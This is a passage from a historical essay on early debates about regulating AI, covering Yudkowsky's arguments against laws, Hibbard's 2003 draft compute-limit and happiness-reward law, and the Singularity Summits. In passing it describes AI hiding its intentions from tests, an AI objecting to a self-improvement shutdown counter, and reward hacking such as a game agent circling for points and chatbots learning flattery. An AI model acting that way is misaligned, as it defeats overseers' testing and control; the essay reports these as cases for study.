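Yudkowsky argued that even a correct theory would be impossible to enforce. An inspector could easily check compliance with Foresight's rule that nanotechnology replicators' instructions must be encrypted. With more difficulty, an inspector could check whether an AI had some of the structures he recommended. But he did not see how anyone could verify that the programmers had been honest with themselves when they told the AI what was good. He distrusted surface features because promoters had advertised programs as having the same architecture as the human brain when, in his view, they could not compete with an earthworm.

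He compared a law on Friendliness to a law requiring programmers to write modular code. Code is modular when each part does one job and depends little on the others, so that a programmer can change one part without breaking the rest. Programmers who understand this idea will try to follow it anyway, while those who don't can split a tangled program into files that still depend heavily on one another, which makes it look modular but no easier to change.

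Yudkowsky concluded that nobody could write a law that was "objectively verifiable in court" and also guaranteed a Friendly AI. As stated, this is probably true, because it is hard to imagine a list of checkable features that would guarantee that a system able to rewrite itself would behave well.

The comparison is less convincing against laws based on results. A customer who cannot judge a program's code can ask for a change and see how long it takes and what breaks, and a regulator could likewise test what an AI does. Under Yudkowsky's assumptions, such tests might not be enough. He thought designers should plan for an AI that could hide its intentions, and after a hard takeoff a failed test would come too late. But this objection depends on his beliefs about AI, whereas the problem of the tangled program would arise however slowly AI improved.

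A law is worth having if it makes a catastrophe less likely, after counting any harm the law does, even if it cannot guarantee safety. Building codes, for example, do not guarantee that no building will collapse. Yudkowsky applied this standard to his own work. When asked what would happen if something went wrong despite every precaution, he answered that "nothing in this world is perfectly safe" and that the aim was to minimise risk. Selective support does not guarantee safety either. By 2003 Yudkowsky was also asking less of regulation, when he challenged Hibbard to name an enforceable rule that would merely improve the chances of safety.

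The 2001 document already contained one possible rule, Yudkowsky's recommendation that every self-improving program, however primitive, should have an "improvements counter". For example, a program that normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself in a day would stop trying to improve if it made 50,000 without a programmer approving them. If the count still reached 51,000, it would save its state and shut down. He called this a makeshift, because a more advanced AI might notice the counter and object to it, but he thought it useful and fairly easy to program.

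A law could require such a counter. An inspector could read the code and run the program to see whether it stopped, and a court could understand the result. Some developers would cheat by defining "improvement" too narrowly, the same problem as with modular code. But the rule would still catch people who, apparently like Lenat, had never thought about the danger. Yudkowsky recommended the counter even though the rule meets only the first half of his test.

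He came closest to accepting a partial outside safeguard when he discussed a review board of eminent scientists. He conceded that a board that understood less than the average researcher could still do some good if there were so many leading projects that at least one was less competent than the board. But he doubted that this benefit would make up for the chaos the board might cause by imposing its ideas on all the other projects.

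It would not take much for at least one project to be less competent than the board. If each of ten projects had an independent one in ten chance of being less competent, the chance that at least one was would be about 65%. Yudkowsky's cautious assumptions included the possibility that one unfriendly AI among millions could severely damage humanity, which makes the least competent project the one to worry about. He also thought that if computing power became extremely abundant, humanity might get through with ten leading projects "but not a hundred". A board would have the most to do in that situation, and it could limit the chaos if it had the power to stop a project but not to prescribe designs.

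### Bans and rising computing power

Yudkowsky's main objection to relinquishment was that nobody could achieve it. Joy had written that "we" must give up certain technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that humanity was not united enough to be a "we". He argued that even if the United States and most other countries banned AI, growing computing power would bring it within reach of countries that refused to join the ban, then of groups that disobeyed it, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement". He invited anyone who thought the world could give up computing technology to start with nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

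He did think a ban might work for some other technologies. Enough public hostility could keep human cloning rare, secret and expensive, and opponents of cloning might be satisfied with that. He thought AI was different because one success anywhere could change everything.

He expected a failed ban to do harm as well. He repeated his 1999 warning about secret projects and about the technology first reaching the wrong people, who would probably care less about Friendliness. He added that a ban would prevent researchers from sharing ideas about safety. His own earlier plans support the prediction that some developers would evade a ban, since he was preparing to evade one himself. But he cared a great deal about the outcome, so his plans also suggest that those who evade a ban need not be the most careless.

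The argument depends on those people being able to finish the work, which Finney had doubted on the Extropians list, and on safety requiring little extra effort. Losing the lead to careless developers is a disaster if careful ones know how to make AI safe, but if nobody knows how, it matters much less who gets there first, and delay becomes more attractive. The institute, now called MIRI, has since adopted the second view. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the claim that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

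MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposed that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and some AI research. To enforce the limit on scale, inspectors would have to find and measure computers, but they would not have to decide whether any AI was Friendly. This avoids the modular-code problem, though states would still have to be persuaded to agree.

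Yudkowsky wrote only one sentence about controlling hardware in 2001. In 2000 he had noted that the cost of building a chip factory keeps doubling. This makes control easier, because as factories get more expensive, there are likely to be fewer of them for inspectors to watch. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a plan in which China and the United States would both know where all the AI chips are, so neither would have to trust the other. No one has shown that such a plan would work, but it is far less drastic than the worldwide retreat from computing that Yudkowsky thought a ban would require.

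### If takeoff is slow or large companies lead

Each of Yudkowsky's arguments combines a belief about AI with a belief about governments, and someone can accept one without the other.

| Argument | What it assumes about AI | What it assumes about government |
|---|---|---|
| The ablest researchers will lead | Skill matters more than money or hardware | Officials would decide less well than researchers |
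| Congress would pass Asimov-style laws | Such laws cannot control an AI that rewrites itself | Legislators follow intuition and learn slowly |
| Politics would freeze the theory | The theory of safety is unfinished | Laws favour one theory and are slow to change |
| Compliance cannot prove safety | Safety depends on things inspectors cannot see | A law has to rest on objective checks |
| Bans help the least careful | Those who ignore a ban can finish the work | States cannot act together |
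| Delay is costly | Faster hardware makes unsafe AI easier to build | States cannot slow the hardware |

Some of these arguments would hold even in a slow takeoff. In the section on regulation, Yudkowsky complained that laws would be useless or dangerous, but he hardly relied on the idea that AI would advance too quickly for laws to keep up. Legislators could still choose bad rules for a technology that took twenty years to mature, and hardware would still get cheaper in the meantime. However, a slow takeoff would let regulators learn by watching weaker systems fail, revising their rules and testing the next system, which would weaken the objections about Asimov's laws and a frozen theory.

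A slow takeoff would also give rivals more time to catch up, so there would probably be more leading projects and more for a review board to do. The circle continued to disagree about takeoff speed. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects an argument from 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could get so far ahead of the rest.

Yudkowsky's case against regulation weakens more if large companies lead AI development. The researchers' ability no longer protects anyone if their employers set the goals and the budget. Bans and inspections also become more practical, because a company with a lot of hardware is easier to find than a hacker and has more to lose. Yudkowsky partly foresaw this, writing that if funding turned out to matter much more than intelligence, safety would depend on how widely AI researchers accepted a workable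 theory of Friendliness. He hoped to spread the theory by persuasion and did not consider that a company might ignore it unless a law also bound all its competitors.

His warnings about intuitive rules, premature theories and false proofs of safety would still apply after both changes. They are mostly about what a law should contain and when to pass it. His conclusion that regulation would do more harm than good also depends on the assumption that governments would ignore such warnings.

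### Selective support

Yudkowsky liked selective support partly because it did not need a majority. The first person to fund or join a Friendly AI project helps a little, whereas a campaign for a law achieves nothing until it has enough political power. The institute followed this strategy itself by planning its own AI, circulating the theory and urging other projects to adopt it. Unlike Haas's epistemic communities, it took its plan to donors and programmers, not to governments.

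Gieryn would probably have seen some of this as boundary-work too. Yudkowsky had treated regulation in 2000 mainly as an obstacle for supporters to get round, but in 2001, when he was also writing for academics and futurists, he presented it as a threat to safety. He reached his conclusion before he published these later arguments, though they may still be sincere and are specific enough for others to test.

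The institute hoped to hire a "Friendship Evangelist" to help other AI projects with safety. The Evangelist would not work on the institute's own AI and so could sign confidentiality agreements with competitors. This person would have done part of a safety inspector's job, but only for developers who asked.

The institute also asked less of companies than of itself. It wanted a company that seriously thought its AI might become superhuman to build each safety structure one step before it was needed, and to supply the tenth of the content that provided nine-tenths of the benefit. If such a project was in the middle of a hard takeoff and the public was not yet used to the idea of a singularity, Yudkowsky wanted it to call the Evangelist. He did not want the Evangelist to tell anyone else, including Yudkowsky himself, because he feared that news of the takeoff would start a panic.

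## The 2003 debate on the SL4 list over a law for AI

Bill Hibbard answered the Singularity Institute's case against regulation on 9 May 2003. He and Yudkowsky argued about it for the next three weeks on SL4 and, for part of that time, on the AGI list. Near the end, Yudkowsky challenged him to name one enforceable rule, and Hibbard replied with a draft law that set a limit on computing speed.

Most of the messages come from Hibbard's website. He chose which ones to keep, and he shortened two of the messages least flattering to his opponents to one paragraph each. The messages are good evidence of what the main participants argued, but weak evidence of what the rest of the list thought.

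### The hearing in Congress

In his opening message, Hibbard mentioned an earlier SL4 discussion of testimony before "Congressman Brad Sherman's committee". He thought the discussion showed that people working towards the singularity resisted regulation as interference with their research. He gave no title or date for the testimony, but he almost certainly meant the House Science Committee's hearing of 9 April 2003, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*. Sherman, a California Democrat, was a member of the committee, and Sherwood Boehlert of New York chaired it. In *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence*, Sherman (2007) cited that hearing for an expert consensus that computers would exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years.

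Ray Kurzweil was one of the witnesses. According to a summary headed *House Science Committee*, he repeated his warning about driving technology underground and added that people had built a successful "immune system" against computer viruses without regulation.

Sherman was more worried. When the committee later amended a bill on nanotechnology research, he and Chris Bell of Texas asked it to set aside 5% of the research money for social and ethical questions, the same share as in the Human Genome Project. The committee voted this down, according to The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003), published two days before Hibbard's critique. Sherman was asking for studies, not for limits on what anyone could build. If SL4 members saw even that as interference, they were easily alarmed, but Hibbard's one sentence is weak evidence that they did.

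### Hibbard's critique and Yudkowsky's six points

Hibbard mainly complained that the institute had ignored politics. Individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas, he wrote, but wealthy organisations would hire them, buy their results or read them once published. Governments might seize the research, as he said they had done with cryptography in the 1970s. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers costing $5 billion, not on a researcher's $5,000 machine. Corporations would build AIs to seek profit, and governments would build them to seek political and military power. He thought that only a strong public movement, working through a regulatory agency, could make these organisations protect everyone else, much as laws already restrained the makers of cars and household chemicals.

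He connected this to a technical complaint that the institute's guidelines did not rigorously define words such as "valid" and "good", so a company could follow the guidelines and still define the words to suit itself.

Yudkowsky replied that few people wanted to destroy the world on purpose and that the real danger was somebody doing it by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values would also know how to give it values that represented humanity fairly, and he found it hard to believe that such a person would settle for something as "small and mean" as profit. Anyone else would fail to control the AI at all, so people who fought over its values were only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide".

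He added that he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written them themselves. He then listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making and rejected all of them. Hibbard answered each one the next day.

| Assumption that Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | He never said "short-term"; intelligence includes understanding long-term effects |
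| Power depends on computing resources, and everyone has much the same kind of AI | Power depends on computers and algorithms, and powerful organisations will get the algorithms |
| There is no rapid self-improvement and no "first" AI; everyone's AI improves at about the same rate | He never said so, and his book discusses how AIs evolve |
| Giving an AI a morality is easy, and anyone can make one that does anything | He never said that safe AI was easy |
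| Officials can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | Officials already regulate nuclear reactors; it will not be simple |
| Officials can identify choices on which owners and society disagree, and overruling the more competent owners is worth the cost | Owners will want profit or military victory, at other people's expense |

Yudkowsky had overstated Hibbard's position in the first, third and fourth rows. Hibbard more or less accepted the other three. They differed most over the last row. Hibbard thought a competent owner with selfish aims was a serious danger. Yudkowsky thought such a person could hardly exist, because nobody could understand minds well enough to build a safe AI and still want to use it selfishly. He offered no evidence for this, and skilled people have often worked for employers with narrow aims.

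The comparison with nuclear power partly weakened Hibbard's case. Reactor inspectors can rely on well-tested physics and years of operating records, but nobody had anything similar for superhuman AI. He also mentioned that Americans had decided democratically to stop building nuclear plants, which probably did not reassure the many list members who wanted to build AI.

Two other members sided with Yudkowsky. Durant Schoon wanted an AI to understand why its values were good, so that it could work them out again if something corrupted them. If an AI's ascent were very rapid, he wrote, "No regulatory guidelines will be able to help us." Hibbard wanted the public to decide, but Samantha Atkins objected to giving it any authority. She wrote that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra. In 2000 she had urged developers to build trust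 with the public as they worked, but developers could do that without letting the public decide.

### Takeoff speed

On 23 May the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that the two sides disagreed mostly about takeoff speed. In the message, which Hibbard quoted three days later, Goertzel said that government regulation and careful peer review might matter in a soft takeoff, while much of what the institute wrote was more relevant to a hard one. He expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he did not find very reassuring.

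Hibbard agreed that regulation would come too late if the takeoff were fast enough. But he expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away, and the singularity to come years or even decades after them. His reason was the grounding problem, which is how to connect symbols with experience. He argued that a machine could not reason intelligently about horses unless it connected the word with the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses, and that this would take much faster computers. He thought even a superhuman machine would then need a great deal of experience to develop good judgement.

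Yudkowsky had already given Goertzel's suggestion some support. He had told Hibbard that he was worried only about AIs capable of a hard takeoff, and that he might dismiss disputes over other powerful programs as "ordinary politics".

But takeoff speed explains only part of the disagreement. Yudkowsky's doubts about legislators, as in 2001, did not depend on a hard takeoff, and neither did Atkins's doubts about voters. Hibbard's distrust of wealthy owners would make sense at any speed that still let the owners choose what to build.

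Goertzel later became more openly sceptical of the institute. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he reconstructed its argument that an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design would probably have a hard takeoff and then probably have no place for humans. He thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but he rejected the premises.

### Hibbard's draft law

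On 26 May Yudkowsky set a challenge that he said no supporter of AI regulation had yet met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the chances of a safe singularity if the government tried to enforce it. In his reply on 29 May, Hibbard admitted that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement, and said that professionals would have to refine his ideas.

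The one-sentence rule applied to any machine that could perform at least N mathematical operations a second and that learned, meaning that its responses to inputs changed over time. Such a machine would have to start with human happiness as its only reinforcement value, which is what counts as a reward when a machine learns from the results of its actions. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and the program's output would be the reward.

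Hibbard guessed that N might be about 10^15. He wanted a figure high enough to leave ordinary computing unregulated, but low enough that no machine below it could be much more intelligent than a person. Most weather models would be exempt even above N because they did not learn. Harmless learning systems that needed more power could apply for exemptions, and courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

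He described two ways to enforce the rule. In the strict version, only a government project could develop learning machines above the limit. It would have huge resources, partly to attract talented designers who might otherwise join illegal projects, and it could include several competing designs. In the milder version, private projects could also get licences if they accepted inspectors in their design teams and convinced them that the design complied. The national academies of science and engineering would oversee the reviews in both versions.

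The strict version amounts to prohibition for everyone except the state. This is awkward for Hibbard, who had written three days earlier that prohibiting AI was technically impossible. His critique had also warned that governments would build AIs for military and political power. On feasibility, he argued that enforcement only had to last until a safe AI arrived. To guard against government misuse, he proposed an "aggressive public movement" to keep the government honest, and treaties against military use of learning machines above the limit.

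Hibbard's most inventive idea was to put controls in the chips themselves. He noted that chip factories, unlike chips, were not everywhere, and that companies were already discussing a scheme called TCPA that would build copyright protection into every chip. He opposed that scheme but wanted to borrow its method. Every chip faster than N/M, where M was 1,000 or 10,000, would detect when it was part of a large cluster working on one closely connected problem, and would stop unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. The government could also forbid open sales of such chips and let only inspected server centres have them.

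With N at 10^15, the threshold for a single chip would be 10^12 or 10^11 operations a second. If it were 10^12, someone could exceed the 10^15 limit without using any controlled chips, by connecting 2,000 chips that each run at 9 × 10^11, for a total of 1.8 × 10^15. Hibbard included a similar case among his "wild cards", in which Saddam Hussein buys a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hires brilliant designers to work in a remote part of Kazakhstan.

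He relied on ordinary police work to deal with such projects. A large project needs many people, and he expected some of them to take bribes or fall out and inform on one another. He also thought that machine intelligence would almost certainly appear first in large computing facilities, not in garages. His example was a facility that ran at 4 × 10^13 operations a second, a twenty-fifth of his limit. International bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, would coordinate regulation and inspections abroad.

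### His replies to objections

Hibbard had answered most of the general objections on 26 May, before he wrote the draft. Some people thought officials were too stupid to understand AI. He replied that the government had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project, and that designers would have to prove to inspectors that their designs were safe. This partly answers the objection, because an inspector who does not understand a design can refuse a licence. But Yudkowsky had worried in 2001 about programmers who had deceived themselves, and such programmers might mislead an inspector without meaning to.

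Others said that rules would slow the honest projects and let the dishonest ones win. Hibbard answered, as Finney had in 2000, that secrecy would slow the dishonest ones too, because they would have to hide their computers, staff and use of networks. He also imagined a federal project with a budget on the scale of national defence, then about $400 billion a year. Such a budget would probably outweigh any delay from inspections, but Hibbard's argument assumes that frightened politicians would pay for the project and that its staff would know how to make AI safe.

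He had weaker answers about other countries. He called unregulated AI abroad a "disturbing problem" and hoped that the number of non-democracies would keep falling, that democracies would learn to cooperate, and that their greater wealth would let them finish first. He conceded that an illegal AI might help someone destroy the world with nanotechnology, but thought this less likely than disaster from unregulated AI, whose probability he put close to 1. He gave no calculation for that figure, though much of his case depends on it. Someone who put the risk at 20% might not accept police informers and locked chips to reduce it.

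Hibbard admitted that his plan could fail in other ways. A new technology such as quantum computing might give anyone with $100 million a machine capable of 10^30 operations a second. Goertzel's own AI project, Novamente, might reach human-level intelligence at only 10^11 operations a second, far below the limit. Hibbard did not think any plan could cover every contingency, and he expected the strategy to change as events did.

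### What the limit would have caught

A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so a machine at Hibbard's limit would do about 3 × 10^22 operations in a year. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. A machine running at Hibbard's limit would take about 317 years to reach that total:

10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 317 years

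Yet 10^15 operations a second is about the top speed of one AI chip of the 2020s. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, reaches it in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use to train AI. Companies finish training in weeks because they use thousands of chips together. For example, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would do 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

Hibbard's law would have covered a computer with a single H100 chip if the computer could learn. This depends on what counts as an operation, which he did not specify. In the 64-bit arithmetic common in scientific computing, the chip performs fewer than 10^14 operations a second, so the computer would be exempt.

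His limit for individual chips would have become outdated much sooner. He set it at 10^12 operations a second, which he thought should be plenty for pictures and sound and was about where forecasters expected chip technology to stop improving. Sony's PlayStation 4 passed that speed in 2013, so under the ban on open sales, its graphics chip could have been sold only to inspected server centres.

Hibbard's figure is a limit on a computer's speed, whereas the EU figure is the total number of operations used to train one model. An inspector could apply Hibbard's limit to a machine before anyone switched it on, and a chip could help to enforce it. To apply the EU figure, a regulator has to know how many chips the developer used, for how long and how intensively. A developer with slow computers can still reach a total by running them for longer, but this doesn't increase their speed. Reaching 10^25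 operations in 100 days takes an average of about 1.2 × 10^18 a second, more than 1,000 times Hibbard's limit.

Both kinds of limit go out of date. Faster chips let a desktop reach a rate that once required a supercomputer, and better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less total computation. Hibbard had a good reason to choose a rate, because he expected an AI to keep learning for as long as it ran, with no separate training period to measure. Most chatbots now learn mainly before release, so a computer that only runs a finished model might not count as "learning" under his definition, even if the model were dangerous.

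It is unclear whether any later work on compute thresholds cites Hibbard's email. The similarity between them does not show that the later work drew on the email. Leitl had already pointed out in 2000 that hardware would limit what an AI could do, and anyone looking for something an inspector can count is likely to think of computers.

### The happiness rule

The value the draft law required was much weaker than the plan for enforcing it. About an hour and a half after Hibbard posted the draft, Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy the rule with a drug that made everyone look happy, or with "quintillions" of microscopic mannequins with happy expressions. The AI would seem safe until it had the power to replace people, so tests on a weak version would not reveal the problem.

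Hibbard replied that a machine that pursued such crude rewards would not be intelligent. An intelligent one, he argued, would learn that people are happy when they have a loving family, freedom, friends and useful work, and unhappy when they are addicted to drugs. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

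This does not answer the objection. A machine may accurately predict what makes people happy and still act to increase the signal its designers chose to reward. Hibbard would not swap his wife for a recording because he cares about her and not only about the sound, but his rule does not ensure that an AI would make the same distinction. Much simpler systems have since shown this problem. In 2016, OpenAI researchers rewarded a program for its score in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle in a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

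Hibbard made a better point about the alternative when he complained that the institute avoided his problem only by leaving its goal undefined. Any goal that a machine can learn from needs some connection to things it can observe. Developers later adopted a method similar to his. They train one model to predict which answers people prefer and use its predictions to reward a chatbot. This has made chatbots useful, but it has also taught some of them to flatter their users.

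A law would have made the flaw worse by requiring every licensed project to share it, with inspectors checking that each powerful AI had the same bad goal. The draft illustrates why Yudkowsky had warned in 2001 against writing one theory of safety into law.

A government could replace the happiness rule with tests or limits on scale and still keep the licences, the inspectors and the chip controls. Even the strict version might have passed Yudkowsky's test in one respect, because it would have reduced the number of projects. He had written in 2001 that humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred.

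Yudkowsky did not consider that possibility in the passages that Hibbard kept. He treated the mistake as proof that democracy was dangerous here, arguing that Congress could not understand "how little it knows" and that politicians with the voters behind them would lack the humility to survive the singularity. But Hibbard was a computer scientist writing a first draft for a mailing list, and his error is weak evidence of what Congress would have passed after hearing from critics such as Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky remarked that if he wanted regulations, he would ban Hibbard's kind of reinforcement learning. He meant this as a jibe, but the rule is fairly specific, and an inspector could check it more easily than Friendliness. Hibbard retorted that the ban would make AI safe "by eliminating intelligence".

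### Whose forecasts held up

Hibbard was mostly right about who would build powerful AI. He predicted that individuals would have the ideas and wealthy organisations would acquire them, which is very close to what happened. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained an image-recognition network on two consumer graphics cards and beat every rival in a major competition. Google bought their company the following year. The largest AI data centres now cost more than the $5 billion he imagined. He also expected the dangerous AIs to be those that could form close personal relations with huge numbers of people, an unusual worry in 2003. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots.

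Others on the SL4 list had begun to think along similar lines. In December 2004 Justin Corwin, who was trying to interest investors in AI research, doubted that AI was "something to be solved with few people with no money". He expected a series of plateaus and perhaps many projects succeeding at about the same time. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could say how many people a problem needed before knowing how to solve it, and called gradual progress "a nice fantasy". Corwin's view has held up better so far. But he saw no reason why AI should need specialised hardware, so he did not foresee the dependence on it that made Hibbard's chip controls possible.

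Hibbard was right that the buildings would be visible, but less clearly right about the work done inside them. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide, and companies announce their best-known models. But they keep many of their methods secret, and an inspector who knows where the computers are may not know what they are doing.

Yudkowsky rightly warned in his first reply that with "truly insane amounts of computing power", people might "brute-force" AI without understanding it, a risk Hibbard hardly discussed. Developers have since made much of their progress by training larger networks on more data, and they still understand only part of how those networks work. This supports Yudkowsky's fear of accidents, but it undermines his reason for trusting the ablest researchers to lead and makes control of large computers look more useful than he allowed.

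Events since 2003 fit Hibbard's expectation about takeoff speed better than Yudkowsky's, because AI has improved gradually over many years and governments have been able to watch. That does not rule out a later hard takeoff or refute Yudkowsky's claim, which was about what would happen once an AI could improve itself well enough.

Some of Hibbard's other forecasts turned out to be wrong. Language models learned to reason about horses and many other things mostly from text, without the sensory experience he thought essential. He was confident that a frightened public would not allow unregulated AI, just as it would not allow unregulated nuclear power, but companies released powerful chatbots without needing a licence comparable to one for a nuclear reactor. Democracy also did not keep spreading as he had hoped.

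Sherman was still raising the subject twenty years after the hearing. In *Issues of the Day*, Sherman (2023) told the House that it had "squandered at least 23 years" and that private companies would spend their money on making AI profitable, not trustworthy. He wanted 10% of spending on AI research to go towards preventing and detecting self-awareness and ambition in machines, twice the share the committee had refused him for nanotechnology in 2003.

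## The Singularity Summits and the computer scientists' response at Asilomar, 2006–2009

Until 2006, most of the argument about AI and government took place on email lists. In April of that year, Yudkowsky (2006) announced a free public conference to the SL4 list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. The Summit became an annual event. In 2008 the president of the main American association of AI researchers commissioned a panel whose work came to include trying to calm the hopes and fears that such events encouraged. Many of the Summit speakers expected superhuman machines within decades and most of the panel did not, but neither group proposed much of a role for governments.

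### Organisers, money and audiences

Stanford University's Symbolic Systems Program hosted the first Summit on 13 May 2006. The co-sponsors included the Singularity Institute, Kurzweil's website, a student transhumanist group and Clarium Capital, a hedge fund run by Peter Thiel. Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and a prominent libertarian, moderated the event with Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director.

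MIRI's page *Singularity Summit* names the institute, Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders. But at the time, according to Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, Emerson corrected the blog for calling the institute the main force behind the Summit, which he described as Stanford's event. He added that Thiel had become involved partly because Yudkowsky's work had impressed him. Having a libertarian sponsor probably does not explain the lack of talk about regulation, since the institute had published its case against regulation five years earlier and, by Emerson's account, Thiel came to it partly because he already liked its work.

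The Singularity Summit at Stanford filled more than 1,800 seats and had another 1,000 people on its waiting list, according to Kurzweil's publicist, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*. Later Summits were smaller and charged for entry. About 600 people attended in San Francisco in September 2007, and one speaker joked about the $50 they had paid (Bailey 2007, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*). More than 800 attended in New York in October 2009, when a weekend ticket cost $498 (Myers 2009, *Machine Intelligence*).

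### The 2006 programme and Hibbard's question

The press release that Yudkowsky forwarded listed a question for each of nine speakers. Kurzweil would ask whether the takeoff would be soft or hard and how humans would stay in control. Yudkowsky would ask how to shape an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, so that it benefited humanity. None of the questions mentioned laws or governments.

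Three days before the Summit, Hibbard (2006) complained in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that none of the speakers' published statements suggested they would argue for regulating intelligent machines. He thought this omission would weaken the Summit. Among the speakers most likely to argue for regulation, Bostrom had written about regulating nanotechnology and biotechnology, but Hibbard knew of nothing by him about regulating AI. Hibbard described Yudkowsky as clear about the dangers of AI and "equally clear about his contempt for any regulation".

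Hibbard also thought Kurzweil was pessimistic about regulating AI, and quoted his view that no "purely technical strategy" could work because a greater intelligence would always get around a lesser one's measures. That quotation is about technical safeguards, so it is weak evidence of Kurzweil's views on laws. Hibbard asked in *two questions for Ray Kurzweil* (Hibbard, 2006) whether an AI that valued human happiness would have any motive to escape such measures. His question returned to the happiness rule from his draft law, which Yudkowsky had attacked in 2003.

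Hibbard wanted James Hughes to argue for regulation. Hughes (2006) replied in a thread called *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, agreeing that people discussing superintelligence had neglected regulation. Another list member had proposed Hibbard as a speaker, and Hughes also suggested Gary Marchant, a law professor who had written about how well global rules on genetics and nanotechnology worked. Hughes supported regulation partly because he thought moderate rules could prevent calls for a complete ban, a point he had also made in his earlier criticism of the Extropians.

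When another list member suggested that Hibbard submit questions to the Summit, he sent one asking Yudkowsky whether the institute intended to build AI before anyone else and have it "take over the world before governments have time to react". If not, he asked, how would anyone enforce its design "other than through government action?"

This was a good question, because a Friendly AI protects nobody if another project can still build an unfriendly one. In 2001 Yudkowsky had relied on persuading other projects and on building a Friendly AI early. Persuasion does not stop projects that remain unconvinced, and being first is enough only if the first AI can then stop or outgrow all the later ones, which is close to the plan that Hibbard described. The other possibility, which Hibbard did not mention, is that developers might adopt safe designs voluntarily because unsafe ones did not work well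 enough to sell. That would deal with many ordinary faults, but not with a fault that stays hidden until the AI is powerful, which was the kind Yudkowsky feared most.

In April, Kip Werking, a reader of the Fight Aging! blog, had challenged Emerson in a similar way. The institute's supporters said they dreaded the singularity, so Werking asked why they did not try to delay it, "even for a day". He quoted the institute's website, which still promised to accelerate the singularity. Emerson replied that some of the site was four or five years out of date, and that the institute now wanted to find out whether Friendly AI was possible and, if so, to create it. He thought somebody would probably build self-improving AI one day anyway.

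Another supporter, Michael Anissimov, told Werking that they spent much of their time arguing that the singularity was more likely to go wrong than right. Yudkowsky's 1999 mailing list had been far more optimistic. But neither Anissimov nor Emerson took up the suggestion of delay or mentioned asking a government for it. Pessimism about AI therefore did not lead directly to support for regulation, though it eventually helped produce that support at MIRI.

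### Bill McKibben and the other critics

The programme did include an opponent, the environmental writer Bill McKibben. Hibbard described him as wanting to prohibit all the radical new technologies, and considered such a ban both shameful and politically impossible.

The live reports describe McKibben's talk, "Being good enough", differently. One blogger, quoted in the Fight Aging! roundup, wrote that he mainly objected to people who hoped to live forever, and argued that humans were less happy than they had been fifty years before. He questioned whether the future the other speakers wanted was worth having, a subject Yudkowsky had barred from his 1999 list. This is a reason to give up a technology, but not a proposal for what to ban or how to enforce the ban.

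Another blogger complained that the largest applause had gone to "those with the most reactionary views". The blogger did not name these speakers, and applause is a crude measure, but the complaint suggests that the 2006 audience, which attended for free, was less convinced than most of the speakers.

Others doubted the evidence. According to *Is the singularity near?* (2006), an attendee's account, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked for much more rigorous discussion. Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, said little about the singularity and described Stanley, his team's driverless car, which had won a desert race in 2005. Thrun was the only Summit speaker who later joined the AI association's panel.

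### Licences and state ownership at the 2007 Summit

Hughes got his invitation the following year. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, Hughes (2007) told the audience that his background was in bioethics, politics and public policy, and added, "Apparently some of you hate that, I've just heard." He agreed with most Singularitarians that AGI was likely and dangerous, but he thought they tended to admit that it might kill everyone and then go "full speed ahead" because they assumed somebody would make it friendly.

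Hughes thought that people worried about AI should do the same kind of work as people worried about nuclear war, who can pursue arms control, diplomacy and international policing. He did not expect "three guys in their shorts" in a laboratory to solve the world's problems. He also doubted that a friendly AI would stay friendly, because it might edit its own motives.

Hughes was more worried about simpler threats than superintelligence, such as programs that evolved on the internet and were no smarter than cockroaches but very hard to get rid of. His example was the Storm worm, which had infected up to two million computers and attacked researchers who tried to examine it. He wanted governments and security companies to watch for such programs and develop defences. He pointed out that states already had some relevant rules. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, about 40 countries had agreed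 to control exports of weapons and technologies with military uses, including supercomputers and encryption software. As far as he had heard, nobody else had mentioned the arrangement that weekend.

He ended with his boldest proposals. If people need a licence to drive a car, he said, they might need one to use an AI system that was just as dangerous. If only governments may own nuclear weapons, perhaps only governments should own superintelligent machines above a certain level. And perhaps people should discuss banning some technologies, since in some situations it might not be "better to be dead than to delay the Singularity".

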